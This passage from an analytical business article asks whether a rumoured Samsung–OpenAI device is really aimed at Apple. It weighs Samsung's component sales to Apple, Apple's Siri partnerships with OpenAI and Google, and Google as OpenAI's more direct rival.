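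The shortage is also helping Apple gain market share. IDC expects iPhone shipments to fall by only 2.8% in 2027, to 247 million, which would raise Apple's share of all phones shipped to about 26%, from roughly 23% in 2026. Samsung is doing better than its Chinese competitors, but it may want to offer something the iPhone doesn't.

OpenAI's work with Ive and its hiring of other former Apple staff show that it wants to match Apple's standards. They are weaker evidence that it is hostile to Apple, because almost any newcomer to consumer hardware would try to hire people from Apple.

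OpenAI and Apple also seem to be developing the same kinds of products. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that Apple was working on smart glasses, a pendant and AirPods with cameras, all designed to work with an iPhone. The cameras would give Siri a view of its surroundings, and OpenAI reportedly plans something similar for its own devices. Fortune (2026) describes the companies as partners that are increasingly rivals and says both want the new market for AI devices. *OpenAI vs. Apple?* (Shontell, 2025) had already portrayed Altman as preparing for a contest with Apple that could matter more than the race between AI models.

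Altman has been more polite in public. The day after Apple sued OpenAI, he wrote on X that he was "not afraid of Apple" but had "tremendous respect" for it, according to Information Age. He called it an "s-tier company", meaning one of the very best. He may still compete with Apple, but he hasn't described the proposed Samsung device as a way of doing so.

### Samsung sells to Apple too

Samsung's interests are more complicated than OpenAI's because Apple is one of Samsung's biggest customers. Samsung makes many of the iPhone's OLED screens and some of its memory. In August 2025, Apple announced that Samsung's factory in Austin, Texas, would supply chips for Apple products, including the iPhone. When someone buys an iPhone instead of a Galaxy, Samsung loses a phone sale but still earns some money from the parts.

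Samsung has kept supplying Apple through years of competition and a patent war that began in 2011, so it could presumably make a device with OpenAI without immediately losing Apple's orders. But Apple prefers to have more than one supplier, and it could move some orders elsewhere if Samsung used what it learned from them in a joint product. Because of Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI, Samsung's engineers would also need to be sure that any design OpenAI showed them contained nothing that belonged to Apple.

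Apple buys from Samsung's chip and display divisions and competes with its phone division. Samsung therefore has a reason to describe any cooperation with OpenAI as a new product rather than a campaign against a customer. An alliance against Apple would also be harder to justify to the chip and display divisions than to the phone division.

### Apple's dealings with OpenAI and Google

OpenAI is also a supplier to Apple. Apple added ChatGPT to Siri in December 2024 so that Siri could pass difficult questions to it. In June 2026 Apple presented a new Siri app for iOS 27, which opens with Siri but lets the user switch to ChatGPT (Mendes, 2026, *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*). Apple sued OpenAI in July, but the partnership was still in place at the time of JURIST's report, *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026).

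OpenAI said in a court filing that ChatGPT's use through Apple's software had "dramatically underperformed" (Mendes, 2026, *OpenAI says Apple Intelligence users showed little interest in ChatGPT integration*). MacRumors' *ChatGPT in Siri 'Persistently Underperforming,' Says OpenAI* (2026) explains that people had to go through several steps to turn ChatGPT on.

OpenAI had a reason to emphasise the failure. It was defending itself against Elon Musk's AI company, which accuses OpenAI and Apple of colluding to shut out competitors. A deal that few people use looks less harmful to competition. Still, the explanation is plausible, because people rarely change the default settings on their phones.

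OpenAI could expect the same problem again if Samsung added ChatGPT to a Galaxy phone as one option behind Gemini. That arrangement is the safest for Samsung, but it is also the one OpenAI has most reason to refuse. To avoid the problem, OpenAI would have to ask for the default position, which Google pays for, or for a device of its own.

Apple has meanwhile given Google a larger role. In January, the two companies jointly announced a multi-year collaboration in which Apple bases its next models on Gemini and Google's cloud technology (Google, 2026). The models help power Siri, and Apple runs them on its devices and in Private Cloud Compute. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the deal isn't exclusive and that Apple tested technology from OpenAI and Anthropic before choosing Google. Earlier reports put the price at around $1 billion, but the companies haven't disclosed it.

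In its Siri deal with Google, Apple keeps the customer, the data and the final product, and Google is in effect a parts supplier. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said in June that the new Siri contains no code from the Gemini app. Apple also doesn't use the models that Google gives its own customers or the systems that deliver them, according to Miller (2026), in *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI*. If Samsung supplied OpenAI in the same way, Samsung would be in Google's position, and OpenAI would keep the customer, the data and the final product.

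### Google may be the more direct rival

OpenAI competes with Google in more areas than with Apple. Gemini competes with ChatGPT as an app, as a model for developers and as the assistant built into phones. Google provides the main assistant on Samsung's phones and the technology behind Apple's assistant, so it reaches people through both the largest phone brands. OpenAI reaches most of its users through an app they have to install and open.

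A device with Samsung would help with that problem directly. Farooqui's March article calls the leading Android brand "Google's most valuable asset". If Samsung gave OpenAI the main place on a widely sold device, Google would lose part of its best route to customers. Apple would face one more competitor, but its own products and its deal with Google would carry on as before.

OpenAI's first product, a speaker, may not threaten the iPhone much, since its buyers would still need a phone. A later OpenAI phone would compete with Apple, but also with Google's Pixel and every expensive Samsung Galaxy.

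OpenAI has a motive to compete with Apple. Calling the project an "alliance" implies that Samsung shares that motive, but there is much less evidence for this. Samsung would risk parts sales to Apple, payments and software from Google, and some of its own phone sales. It might accept those risks for a new category of device if it kept the customer relationship and shared the subscription revenue, but it has little reason to accept them just to help OpenAI take sales from Apple.
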